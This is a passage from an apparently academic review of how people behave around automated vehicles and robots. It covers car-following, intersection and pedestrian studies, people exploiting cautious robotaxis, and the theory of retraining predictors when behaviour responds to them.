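Zhang, Masoud and Masoud, in *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behaviour of Human Drivers*, also used the Lyft recordings and found shorter and less variable headways behind the automated cars. They wanted to include only drivers who knew what they were following, but had to infer this from the driving. If a driver's headway changed without a recent change in the automated car's speed, they treated that as the moment of recognition and discarded the earlier data. If they found no such change, they assumed that the driver had known all along, because the cars carried conspicuous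 sensors. This procedure can't establish awareness, since a driver may close the gap for many other reasons, and people often fail to notice even an empty driver's seat. Some of their comparison data also came from a separate dataset of human-driven traffic on different roads.

Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, used the Lyft data to test whether something other than a change in drivers' behaviour could shorten the headways. They considered three possibilities:

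- The recordings may have caught drivers in different states of following, such as steady driving or speeding up, depending on which kind of car was in front.
- Automated cars may vary less in how they drive than human drivers do.
- Automated cars may have a different driving style, which affects how closely others can follow.

By sorting the data and running simulations, they found that all three contributed.

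A difference in driving states could make the average headway shorter behind automated cars even if nobody drove differently behind them. Suppose everyone keeps a headway of 2 seconds in steady traffic and 3 seconds when the car in front is pulling away. If steady traffic makes up 70% of the recordings behind automated cars but only 50% of those behind human-driven cars, the average headways are 2.3 and 2.5 seconds. That 0.2-second difference is larger than the one Wen and colleagues found.

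The other two possibilities are conduct effects. A driver can safely stay closer to a car that rarely brakes sharply, whoever is driving it. *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that Waymo's cars kept longer headways than human drivers and left more room when stopped. An identity effect could still contribute, since conduct may explain only part of the difference.

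*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a simulator experiment, provides a cleaner example of covariate shift. As the share of automated trucks in traffic increased, drivers spent less of their following time at gaps below one second (7.7%, down from 13.9%). They spent 28% of their time behind cars at gaps below 1.5 seconds, but only 13% of their time behind trucks, and neither figure changed significantly as automated trucks became more common. The overall drop came from drivers being behind trucks more often. A predictor that accounts for the type of vehicle in front would need no correction here, while one that gives a single forecast for all following would predict too many short gaps.

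### Separating looks from driving

In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020) changed how a real car looked without changing how it drove, to separate people's responses to its driving from their responses to knowing it was automated. Ten people each made 14 runs behind either an automated or a human-driven car, at speeds of up to 60 km/h. The automated car looked different from the human-driven one in some runs but not in others.

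Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in how drivers followed automated and human-driven cars when they could not tell them apart. When the automated car was recognisable, some drivers kept shorter headways behind it ("believers"), some kept longer ones ("sceptics"), and some didn't react ("insensitive drivers"). The researchers conclude that trust in the technology matters more than how the car drives.

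If this is right, the effects of believers and sceptics on the average headway could cancel out, even though the predictor is wrong about both groups. To improve, it would need information about each driver's attitude, such as how that driver had behaved behind automated cars before.

The study had only ten drivers, and the researchers used an algorithm to group them using their driving. Such an algorithm will find groups in almost any data, even when the differences are due to chance. Drivers were called believers because they followed closely, so the label doesn't show that belief was the reason they did.

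Other experiments that Reddy and colleagues review suggest that an automated vehicle's conduct affects drivers even when they don't recognise the automation. In one, drivers' speed was about 19% less volatile behind an ordinary-looking car that reproduced an automated vehicle's speeds than behind a car that reproduced a human driver's speeds. In a simulator study, the median headway fell from 2.09 seconds when none of the surrounding cars were automated to 1.35 seconds when all of them were. This reduction of 0.74 seconds is about five times the difference that Wen and colleagues found on real roads. The automated cars in the simulator drove closer together, reacted faster and kept strictly to the speed limit, but they looked like any others, so it is hard to attribute the reduction to their identity.

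Reddy and colleagues varied cars' appearance and driving style separately in a simulator experiment. Each of the 47 participants drove in four scenarios, which combined each appearance (automated or human-driven) with each driving style (automated or human). Automated-style cars kept to the speed limit and maintained constant headways, while human-style cars went slightly over the limit and varied their headways. The researchers showed participants beforehand what an automated car would look like.

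The analysis covers the last stretch of the route, where participants followed a slow-moving line of cars on a single lane for about six minutes. On this stretch, the car in front differed only in how it looked. Participants had seen the automated or human driving style earlier, at motorway ramps and intersections. The experiment therefore tests whether people remember how such cars drive and expect the same later, but not how they respond to the driving in front of them.

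To describe each person's driving, Reddy and colleagues fitted the Intelligent Driver Model, which gives a car's acceleration as

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The driver accelerates towards a desired speed $v_0$, but holds back as the actual gap $s$ shrinks towards the desired gap $s^*$. The desired gap is the distance kept when stopped, $s_0$, plus a safe time gap $T$ multiplied by the speed $v$, plus an allowance for the closing speed $\Delta v$. The other parameters are the maximum acceleration $a$, the comfortable braking rate $b$ and an exponent $\delta$. A variant, IDM+, was also fitted. It uses only the stronger of the two restraints (approaching the desired speed or approaching the car ahead) instead of adding them.

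For each drive, the software searched for the parameters that best reproduced the distance to the car in front. (In *Characterizing Human–Automated Vehicle Interactions*, distance was also the measure that best revealed changes in how people follow automated vehicles.) Reddy and colleagues then estimated how appearance and driving style moved each parameter. The table gives the estimates from the original model first and from IDM+ second, with asterisks marking those that were statistically significant:

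| Parameter | Car in front looks automated | Earlier cars drove in automated style |
|---|---|---|
| Distance when stopped, $s_0$ | −1.3 m\*, −1.6 m\* | −0.4 m, −0.2 m |
| Safe time gap, $T$ | −0.06 s, +0.10 s | +0.06 s, +0.08 s |
| Maximum acceleration, $a$ | −0.02 m/s², −0.09 m/s² | −0.14 m/s², −0.08 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking, $b$ | +0.2 m/s², +0.4 m/s² | +0.2 m/s², +0.6 m/s² |
| Desired speed, $v_0$ | −6.4 km/h\*, −1.6 km/h | −3.8 km/h, −3.7 km/h |

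Participants stopped about a metre and a half closer to a car that looked automated, and driving style alone had no significant effect. The drop in desired speed is less convincing because it almost disappears in the IDM+ model. Participants could not overtake, so they had little chance to show what speed they wanted, and Reddy and colleagues warn that the desired-speed parameter partly compensates for errors elsewhere in the model.

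They interpret the shorter stopping distance as a sign of trust. In the original model, people who trusted automated vehicles more stopped even closer, but the effect was borderline significant, and in IDM+ it was not significant.

The evidence for an effect of appearance is also weaker than the table suggests. The estimates of −1.3 and −1.6 m apply to a car that looked automated after earlier cars had driven in a human style. If the earlier cars had driven in an automated style, which is closer to what a real robotaxi would combine with its appearance, the coefficients add up to a reduction of only about 0.3 m for a driver who scores zero on the trust scale. The term that makes this reduction smaller is uncertain, so the experiment can't settle whether the effect shrinks. When Reddy and colleagues compared the four scenarios directly, without adjusting for who was driving or the order of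 the drives, they found no reliable differences in any parameter. Practice had a larger effect than appearance: participants stopped more than two metres closer on their second drive than on their first.

A change of this size would matter for prediction mainly in queues. Even when fitted to an individual drive, the models had a typical distance error of roughly 14 m, about a quarter of the average 56.5 m gap. The effect of appearance was about a tenth of that error.

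These results are compatible with those of Mohammad and colleagues, who found no significant difference in overtaking when people believed that an identically driven oncoming car was automated. Any identity effect was small on average in both experiments, but neither had enough participants to rule out a modest one.

### Intersections, and differences between makers

A developer might hope to learn a single correction for all automated cars. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, tested whether cars from different makers have similar encounters with human drivers. They used Waymo and Lyft recordings from intersections where every approach has a stop sign, so that drivers have to work out who goes first. For each encounter they measured how long after the first car left the point where the paths met the second car arrived there. These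 are the averages for cars whose paths crossed:

| First car, then second car | Waymo recordings | Lyft recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Human-driven, then human-driven | 4.08 s | 4.68 s |
| Automated, then human-driven | 3.83 s | 3.85 s |
| Human-driven, then automated | 5.33 s | 7.35 s |

Waymo's and Lyft's automated cars both waited longer than people did, and Lyft's waited two seconds longer than Waymo's. When an automated car went first, the human driver arrived sooner afterwards than when a person went first, but the difference was significant only in the Lyft recordings.

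When Lyft's cars went second, they also would have needed to brake harder than Waymo's to stop before the meeting point. Rahmani and colleagues calculated the highest braking needed during each approach, which averaged 0.65 m/s² for Lyft's cars and 0.39 m/s² for Waymo's. They think that human drivers were more likely to force Lyft's cars to give way, and that Waymo's cars had a more human-like driving style. But Lyft recorded only in Palo Alto and Waymo in six American cities, so local roads and drivers could account for some of the difference.

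It is also hard to tell whether human drivers behaved differently towards the automated cars. The encounter itself determines which car goes first, and a cautious automated car may go first only in unusually clear situations. If it then crosses slowly, less time passes between its leaving the meeting point and the next driver's arrival, even if that driver behaves no differently. The human drivers' arrival times varied less after a Lyft car than after another person (a standard deviation of 1.28 seconds compared with 2.18), so people may be easier to predict around some automated cars, perhaps because the cars themselves are more consistent.

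### Pedestrians near robots

Many models of pedestrians treat walking as the result of forces. In the social force model, a person's goal pulls them forward while other people and obstacles push them away. Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024), in *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, added a separate force for robots:

$$F = f_{\text{goal}} + f_{\text{people}} + f_{\text{obstacles}} + f_{\text{robot}}$$

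The goal force is the difference between the velocity the person wants and the one they have, divided by the time they take to adjust. Each repelling force has the form

$$f = A\, e^{(d-x)/B}\, \psi$$

where $x$ is the distance to the other body, $d$ is the distance at which the two would touch, $A$ is the strength of the force and $B$ determines how far it reaches. The factor $\psi$ makes things in front of a person count more than things behind. A developer who has only human-human data would have to treat the robot as another pedestrian and give it the same $A$ and $B$.

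Agrawal and colleagues used JRDB, recordings made by a robot moving among people. They estimated the force between people from paths more than three metres from the robot, and the robot's force on people from paths that bent because of it. They left out obstacles because the recordings did not label them. The fitted strength was 7.93 for the robot and 2 for a person, so in the model people avoid the robot about four times as strongly as they avoid one another.

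They then measured the average distance between where the model placed people and where they really walked:

| Paths | How the model treats the robot | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the robot | Ignores it | 0.70 m |
| Near the robot | As another pedestrian | 0.75 m |
| Near the robot | With a force of its own | 0.59 m |

Giving the robot its own force reduced the error near it by about a fifth. But Agrawal and colleagues write only that they tested the model on "a subset" of paths from the same dataset, and don't say they held those paths out of the fitting. If the model was fitted to some of the same paths, much of the improvement could be automatic. The version with a separate force becomes identical to the other when $A$ and $B$ are the same for robots and people, so it should rarely fit the same paths worse.

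The researchers' choice of paths could also exaggerate the benefit. They counted a path as an interaction only if the robot had caused the person to deviate, and a model with a stronger repelling force will do better on paths that bend away. They acknowledge that some people ignore robots or approach them out of curiosity. A deployed robot meets those people too and can't tell in advance who will step aside, so a strong repelling force could make its predictions worse for those who don't.

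The errors of 0.70 and 0.75 m also come from different paths, and a path that bends around anything is harder to predict than a straight one. The increase therefore doesn't isolate the effect of replacing a person with a robot. A fairer baseline would be the model's error on paths that bent around another person.

Day and Karamouzas (2023), in *A Study in Zucker*, tested two neural networks, Trajectron++ and SocialVAE, that had been trained only on human crowds. Six students walked around a lobby with a TurtleBot, a wheeled robot 42 cm tall with a top speed of half a metre per second. The networks observed two seconds of each person's movement and forecast the next 3.2 seconds. Their average errors were 0.16 and 0.15 m, compared with 0.20 m for a simple rule that assumes people keep walking at the same speed in the same direction.

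The networks beat the simple rule, but this is only weak evidence that models trained on people still work near a small robot, because each network made five forecasts and the researchers counted only the best one, while the rule made a single forecast. The networks also improved on the rule by much less than they did in human crowds. The robot may have made people harder to predict, or the students may have walked straighter paths, which would have left less room for improvement. A network trained on people walking near robots would have helped separate these explanations, but Day and Karamouzas had too little data to train one.

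They did find a clear difference when a collision was close. They calculated how soon each person and the robot would collide if neither changed course, and compared how often each value occurred with how often it would if people ignored the robot. In human crowds, two people almost never come within about 0.3 seconds of colliding. People sometimes came closer than that to colliding with the TurtleBot, presumably because it was small and slow and bumping into it would not have been embarrassing or dangerous.

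This seems to conflict with the strong repulsion Agrawal and colleagues found, but they used a different robot and kept only the paths of people who had moved out of its way. A predictor trained on crowds would predict that people avoid a TurtleBot sooner than they do. Such close approaches are brief, so they have little effect on the average error, but a wrong forecast is most likely to end in a collision during them.

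## How people adapt after deployment, and what retraining does

Someone who walks close to a small robot and comes to no harm may walk closer the next day. This adaptation is hard to plan for because a developer's measurements of how people respond in the first month may no longer hold by the sixth. The usual remedy is to retrain the predictor on new records, but retraining changes how the machine behaves, and people then adapt to that too.

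### Learning a machine's habits

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, recorded people learning a car's habits in an online game. The participant's car and a computer-driven car started on opposite sides of a one-lane bridge, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds, earning 13 cents per round minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross. For 18 participants, the other car was always cautious. It drove onto the bridge when it had the right of way, but backed off if the participant drove on too.

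Sixteen of the 18 took the cautious car's turn at least once, and all 16 did it again. They usually needed a few rounds to discover that they could, and then tended to do it at every opportunity. They knew it was unfair, since only 32% of the group described their own driving as fair. A model trained on drivers who respect the right of way would have predicted their behavior well in the first rounds and badly in the later ones, even though the car followed the same rules throughout.

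The other 37 participants met a car that retaliated. If they took its turn, it blocked the bridge and honked for 18 seconds in the next round. Of the 31 who took its turn at least once, 14 never did it again. People can therefore move back towards the rules they follow with each other if the machine retaliates when they break them. Cooper and colleagues did not include a group that believed a person was driving, so participants might also have learned to exploit a human driver who was equally timid.

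People also adapt to pushy machines. In an experiment by Sagheb and colleagues, online participants changed their behaviour on motorways and at intersections, but not significantly at roundabouts, where few had given way at first. In the driving simulator, people learned to anticipate the car's moves and avoid them.

What someone learns from one robotaxi may apply to a whole fleet. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes residents of Rome calmly crossing streets where tourists hesitate, because the residents know how local drivers behave. Those drivers still differ from one another, but a company can run the same software in all its robotaxis, so a person who learns what one does at a stop sign knows more or less what they all do, and can tell other people. Some people may also test machines on purpose, as players seemed to do when they lowered their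 contributions to supposed machines in the public goods game.

### Millard-Ball's crosswalk argument

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to work out where this learning could lead. It treats a pedestrian and a car approaching a crosswalk as players in a game of Chicken, in which the pedestrian has far more to lose from a collision. On most streets today, pedestrians give way even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car is neither drunk nor distracted, and its software makes it obey the law. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) explains that pedestrians can then step out with impunity, provided the car has room to brake.

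The reasoning is easy to write down. Let $q$ be the chance that the car fails to stop, $b$ the benefit of not having to wait, and $c$ the cost of being hit. Stepping out is worthwhile if

$$(1-q)\,b > q\,c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

Suppose being hit is 10,000 times as bad as waiting. A pedestrian should then step out only if the risk is below about 1 in 10,000. If human drivers fail to stop 1 time in 1,000 and automated cars always stop, the pedestrian will wait for the human drivers and walk in front of the automated cars. Going first is the best choice for everyone who meets a car that always yields.

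This requires pedestrians to recognise automated cars, a condition The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* takes from Millard-Ball's paper. With the numbers above, a pedestrian who can't tell automated cars from human-driven ones should wait until about 90% of cars are automated before exploiting them. If automated cars are easy to recognise, people could start as soon as the first ones arrive.

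Pedestrians also need to know that $q$ is very small, which they can't learn from their own experience. Someone who has seen 100 automated cars stop can be confident only that such cars fail to stop less than about 3% of the time. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take around 30,000 crossings without a failure. People would have to rely on the cars' reputation or become overconfident after a few successes. A driver at a stop sign usually risks only a low-speed collision and so needs less evidence, which may be why the reports of exploitation below come largely from drivers.

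Millard-Ball expects the cars' caution to slow them down in dense city centres. Cities could respond by fencing off the road and fining jaywalkers, or by giving pedestrians more of the street. HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?* quotes Millard-Ball saying the model is "certainly not a prediction", because several outcomes are possible, such as companies making their cars less cautious.

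### What people report about robotaxis

Some drivers say openly that they exploit robotaxis. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a TikTok video in which Riley Rojas says she goes ahead of Waymo cars at stop signs, even when they got there first, because she knows they will stop. Viewers of the video also learn that this works.

Waymo has meanwhile made its cars less timid. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, said it has been trying to make them "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). Ludwick said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Bindley compares the cars to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of, but Ludwick's quoted reasons don't include people taking advantage of the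 cars.

Residents have noticed the change. Marc Schreiber told Bindley he was surprised when a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it on a crosswalk. Austin residents quoted by InsideEVs also think the cars have become more aggressive, and one estimates the increase at 15%, apparently without measuring it.

Ludwick's statement is good evidence that Waymo changed how its cars drive, and Rojas's video shows that at least one person exploits them. Neither article reports how often people do this, whether it is becoming more common, or whether it became rarer after the cars changed. Answering those questions would require counting how often people go when it is the car's turn, at the same intersections before and after an update, and comparing this with how often they do it to human drivers.

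Interviews give a broader picture than viral videos. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed 52 people who had encountered driverless cars on the road in American cities. The most common responses were to be more cautious around the cars, let them pass, and wave or gawk at them. Some people took advantage of the cars by cutting them off, slowing them down or crossing recklessly in front of them. The researchers relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour and interviewed each person only once. They submitted the paper in April 2024, well before Bindley reported that the cars had become more assertive.

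These accounts suggest that records of how people respond to a robotaxi can go out of date quickly. People who learned that the older cars always stopped may keep relying on that for a while after an update. During that time, a model trained on the old records might still correctly predict that a driver will cut in, but the updated car is less likely to make room. Once drivers learn about the change, that prediction will be wrong.

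### Changes over months

*Game over for automated vehicles* (2022) tested the game-theoretic argument in real traffic, with automated minibuses in Oslo and Kongsberg, Norway. The researchers repeated surveys and video recordings over several months. In the surveys, pedestrians' behaviour towards the minibuses changed very little, while cyclists seemed to increasingly take advantage of the minibuses' defensive driving.

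The conference abstract reports only the survey results, without figures. Cyclists may have become more willing to admit to pushing in front, or the later surveys may have reached different people. The abstract doesn't explain why cyclists and pedestrians differed. Still, a predictor that applied the same adaptation correction to everyone would have been wrong about at least one group.

People may also get used to a machine and start treating it as they treat other people, which would make a model trained on human-human data more accurate over time. No study lasting weeks or months seems to have documented this. The closest results come from single sessions. Cooper and colleagues found that people went back to taking turns when the car retaliated, but that car was designed to punish people. In the games run by Anwar and Georgalos, the gap between human and AI partners was no longer significant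 by the end, but there may have been too little data left to detect a difference.

Adaptation may also affect how people behave towards each other. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* cites an experiment by Gouy and colleagues in which people followed the vehicle ahead more closely after exposure to platoons, groups of vehicles that travel close together. If such habits carry over to ordinary traffic, human-human records from before the machine was deployed will become a worse guide even to how people drive around each other.

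### Retraining when people respond to the model

A forecast can change what it forecasts. If a navigation app predicts that a side road will be clear, enough drivers may take it to congest it. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economists Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed in the 1950s that at least one forecast will still come true after it is published if the outcome lies within fixed limits and changes continuously with the forecast. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extended the idea to machine learning and asked when retraining will find such a forecast.

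Their theory uses a distribution map, $\mathcal D(\theta)$. For any model parameters $\theta$, the map gives the distribution of situations and responses that will result from deploying that model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $z$ is one record, consisting of a situation and a response. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the forecasts and the behaviour being forecast. In repeated retraining, the developer deploys a model, collects records, fits the next model to those records and deploys that:

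$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal D(\theta_k)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is stable if retraining on its own data gives back the same model. Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three constants:

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data can change when the model changes. Formally, $W_1(\mathcal D(\theta), \mathcal D(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert$, where $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance. This is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
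- The constant $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters change. A large $\gamma$ means that the loss rises steeply on both sides of its lowest point, so the data identify the best parameters clearly.
- The constant $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss, taken with respect to the parameters, can change when a record changes by one unit. (Perdomo and colleagues' version also limits how much the slope can change with the parameters.)

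If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. To see why, compare two deployed models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most $\beta$ times that. Retraining moves the parameters to where the slope is zero. Because the curvature is at least $\gamma$, the two retrained models can be at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times as far apart as the originals. If that factor is below one, every round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable one:

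$$\lVert\theta_k - \theta_{\text{stable}}\rVert \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k}\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_{\text{stable}}\rVert$$

Suppose a robotaxi's model forecasts the average gap, in metres, that drivers accept when they cut in front of it. The car leaves about as much room as the model forecasts drivers need, and drivers get used to it. When the forecast is $\theta$, they accept an average gap of $4 + 0.5\theta$. The developer starts with a forecast of 9.6 metres, roughly the median gap in front of human-driven cars in the Waymo recordings. (The rest of the example is invented.) Drivers accept 8.8 metres, so the developer retrains the model to forecast 8.8. Drivers then accept 8.4, and after the next retraining, 8.2. The forecasts settle at 8 metres, the only value for which $4 + 0.5\theta = \theta$.

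With squared error, $(y-\theta)^2$, both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are 2, so the condition is simply $\varepsilon < 1$. The sensitivity here is 0.5, and the distance from 8 metres halves each time. The next table compares this with two other ways that drivers could respond:

| Forecast (metres) | Drivers accept $4 + 0.5\theta$ | Drivers accept $12 - 0.5\theta$ | Drivers accept $4 + 1.2\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
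| Initial | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| After 1 retraining | 8.8 | 7.2 | 15.5 |
| After 2 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 22.6 |
| After 3 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 31.1 |
| After 4 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 41.4 |

In the second column of responses, drivers accept smaller gaps when the model forecasts larger ones, so the forecasts land alternately above and below 8 metres as they approach it. In the last column, each extra metre in the forecast increases the gap drivers accept by 1.2 metres, so the forecasts grow without limit. Real gaps can't grow forever, so the straight-line relationship would eventually have to break down. Until it did, drivers' behaviour would change again each time the developer retrained the model to match it.

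Retraining can fail to converge if people's behaviour changes suddenly in response to the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. This could happen if drivers always yielded to a car that held back because it expected them not to yield, and never yielded to one that pulled out because it expected them to. Retraining would switch the forecast between 0 and 1 forever, and the forecast would be wrong every time.

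With a finite number of records, retraining is guaranteed only to get close to the stable model. The proof for that case requires $\varepsilon$ to be less than half of $\gamma/\beta$, and uses a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of variables in each record. The guarantee also requires a loss that curves upward everywhere as the parameters change. Neural networks generally don't have such a loss, so the theorem does not ensure that retraining them will work, though it may.

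### Why a stable model need not be the best one

In the gap example, the stable forecast also has the lowest performative risk if drivers vary by the same amount around every average. In general, a stable forecast may not have the lowest risk. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their calculation also applies to merging.

Suppose a model forecasts that drivers will yield with probability $0.5 + \theta$ at long gaps and $0.5 - \theta$ at short ones. As $\theta$ rises, the car pulls out more decisively at long gaps and holds back more clearly at short ones. Drivers respond by yielding with probability $0.7 + 0.2\theta$ at long gaps and $0.3 - 0.2\theta$ at short ones. Retraining settles at $\theta = 0.25$, where the forecasts of 75% and 25% exactly match the rates at which drivers yield, and the Brier score is 0.1875.

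The lowest possible score is 0.183, at $\theta = 1/3$. The model then forecasts that drivers will yield 83% and 17% of the time, while they yield 77% and 23% of the time. Its forecasts are less accurate, but the car's more decisive driving has made drivers more predictable, which lowers the score by more than the inaccuracy raises it. If the developer deployed this model and then retrained it, the forecasts would move back towards 75% and 25%, and the score would get worse.

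Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits the model to current behaviour, from steering, which changes behaviour to make it easier to predict. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model generates never give a reason to change it. A developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on current records, but to check whether it is the best model, they would need to know what people would do under every alternative, including models nobody has deployed.

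Under slightly different conditions, Perdomo and colleagues prove that any stable model is within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of any best model, where $L$ is the most the loss can change when a record changes by one unit. So if people barely respond to the model, a stable model is close to the best one.

Even the best model in this sense is best only at prediction. Suppose a cautious car in Cooper and colleagues' game used a model that correctly predicted that people would always go ahead when it was the car's turn. The car would back off, people would keep doing this, and retraining would change nothing. The model would be stable and have almost no error, but the car would keep losing its right of way.

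### The first step from human-human data

Sensitivity ($\varepsilon$) compares the data from two deployed models. A developer who starts with human-human data has to compare people dealing with each other to people dealing with the machine. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the initial data their own symbol, $\mathcal D_{\text{init}}$, separate from the distribution map. The definition of $\varepsilon$ does not limit how far $\mathcal D_{\text{init}}$ is from the data that the first deployed model will generate.

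Suppose drivers accept $2 + 0.5\theta$ metres instead of $4 + 0.5\theta$, perhaps because they trust any automated car to brake. The sensitivity is still 0.5. With the initial forecast of 9.6 metres, drivers accept 6.8 metres instead of 8.8, so the first model is off by 2.8 metres instead of 0.8. Retraining eventually settles at 4 metres instead of 8. The convergence theorem applies to both cases, and a developer could not tell from $\varepsilon$ which one to expect.

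If people respond only to the fact that the car is automated, and not to anything the model changes, then $\varepsilon$ is zero, and one round of retraining on enough human-machine data gives the best model of its type. Retraining can therefore correct the identity effect once that data exists. But the first model deployed could still be badly wrong, and the theorem doesn't help decide whether it is safe to deploy.

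The map also treats behaviour as a response to the model's parameters, which road users never see. They see how the car drives, which also depends on its other software. If a company makes its cars more assertive without changing the predictor's parameters $\theta$, people's behaviour can still change. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe versions of the theory in which people respond to the model's outputs instead of its parameters. This is more realistic but still wouldn't cover this case.

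### Memory and outside change

In the basic theory, deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever people have experienced before. The theory therefore can't account for what happened on Cooper and colleagues' bridge, where people's behaviour changed over 20 rounds with the same cautious car. It can describe only the behaviour people settle into, not how long they take to reach it. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that traffic might adjust to a navigation app within hours, whereas loan applicants could take years to adjust to a bank's new model.

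Brown and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, add memory by letting the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the model. If $Q_t$ is the distribution at time $t$, then

$$Q_t = \text{Tr}(\theta, Q_{t-1})$$

where $\text{Tr}$ is called a transition map. A model and a distribution form a stable pair when people have stopped adapting to the model and the model is the best fit to what they now do. Brown and colleagues also look for intermediate models, which suit people's behaviour while they are still adapting.

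In the gap example, suppose drivers move only a quarter of the way each month towards the gap they would eventually accept, $4 + 0.5\theta$. With a forecast of 9.6 metres, they would eventually accept 8.8 metres but reach only 9.4 in the first month. If the developer retrains monthly, the next gaps are about 9.2 and 9.1 metres. The difference between the accepted gap and 8 metres shrinks by an eighth each month instead of a half, and drivers still accept about 8.3 metres after a year.

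When people adapt gradually, the monthly errors are smaller because each forecast is only slightly out of date, but the eventual change is easy to underestimate. A developer who tests the first model for a month will see gaps shrink by 0.2 metres. The gaps would eventually shrink by 0.8 metres if that model stayed in use, and by 1.6 metres if it were repeatedly retrained.

A transition map tracks the whole population, but people gain experience at different rates. A commuter may meet robotaxis every day while a tourist meets one for the first time. Sagheb and colleagues instead model each person as having a hidden strategy, such as driving defensively or aggressively, that changes in response to what the machine does. In their model, the way a person's strategy responds can also change over longer periods. The model could represent a driver who yields at first and later speeds up to stop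 the autonomous car from merging, but the machine has to infer the strategy from the driver's behavior.

People's behaviour also changes for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the weather, new traffic laws or another company's robotaxis. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, represent this with a mixture:

$$\mathcal D_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal D(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

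$P_t$ is the part of the data that doesn't depend on the model, and $\alpha_t$ is its share. The condition for retraining to work becomes $\varepsilon < \gamma/\big((1-\alpha_{\min})\beta\big)$, where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest share over the period. This is easier to meet than the original condition. If half of drivers ignore the robotaxi, a slope of 1.2 among the others is 0.6 overall, and the forecasts no longer diverge.

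The outside part can also move the stable model, and retraining then has to follow it. Lee and Zrnic measure how much worse the retrained models do than the model that would be stable at each moment. Added up over time, this shortfall is at most a constant multiple of the initial distance from the stable model plus the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining on the latest records can therefore keep up with slow changes, but may do badly when behaviour changes quickly and unpredictably.

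To apply these results to a robotaxi, a developer would need to know how strongly people respond to changes in the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a distribution map from real deployments. Collecting one would mean deploying many models, which could be expensive or unethical. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but used a formula to simulate how borrowers would respond. A robotaxi company could get a rough estimate by running two versions of its predictor in similar neighbourhoods and comparing how people behave. The company would have to leave both versions and the rest of the software unchanged until people got used to them, which might take months.

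## When a planner acts on the predictions

The losses calculated so far measure how wrong a forecast is, but not how much harm it does. The harm depends on the planner, the part of a system that uses the predictor's output to choose actions. A robotaxi's planner might compare pulling out now, edging forward and waiting for the next gap, then choose the option with the best predicted outcome.

### From a forecast to a decision

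Suppose that pulling out in front of an approaching driver earns the automated car 1 point if the driver yields and costs it 5 points if not. Waiting earns nothing. If the driver yields with probability $p$, pulling out is worth

$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 5 = 6p - 5$$

With a forecast of 0.9, the planner expects to gain 0.4 points and pulls out. If drivers in fact yield to automated cars only 70% of the time, pulling out loses 0.8 points on average, and the car should have waited. The best choice changes at $p = 5/6$, or about 83%, so an error matters only when the forecast and the true rate are on opposite sides of that threshold. Each forecast below is off by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the Brier score in every row:

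| Forecast | True yielding rate | Planner's choice | Average cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | Pull out | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | Wait | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Wait | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | Wait | 0 |

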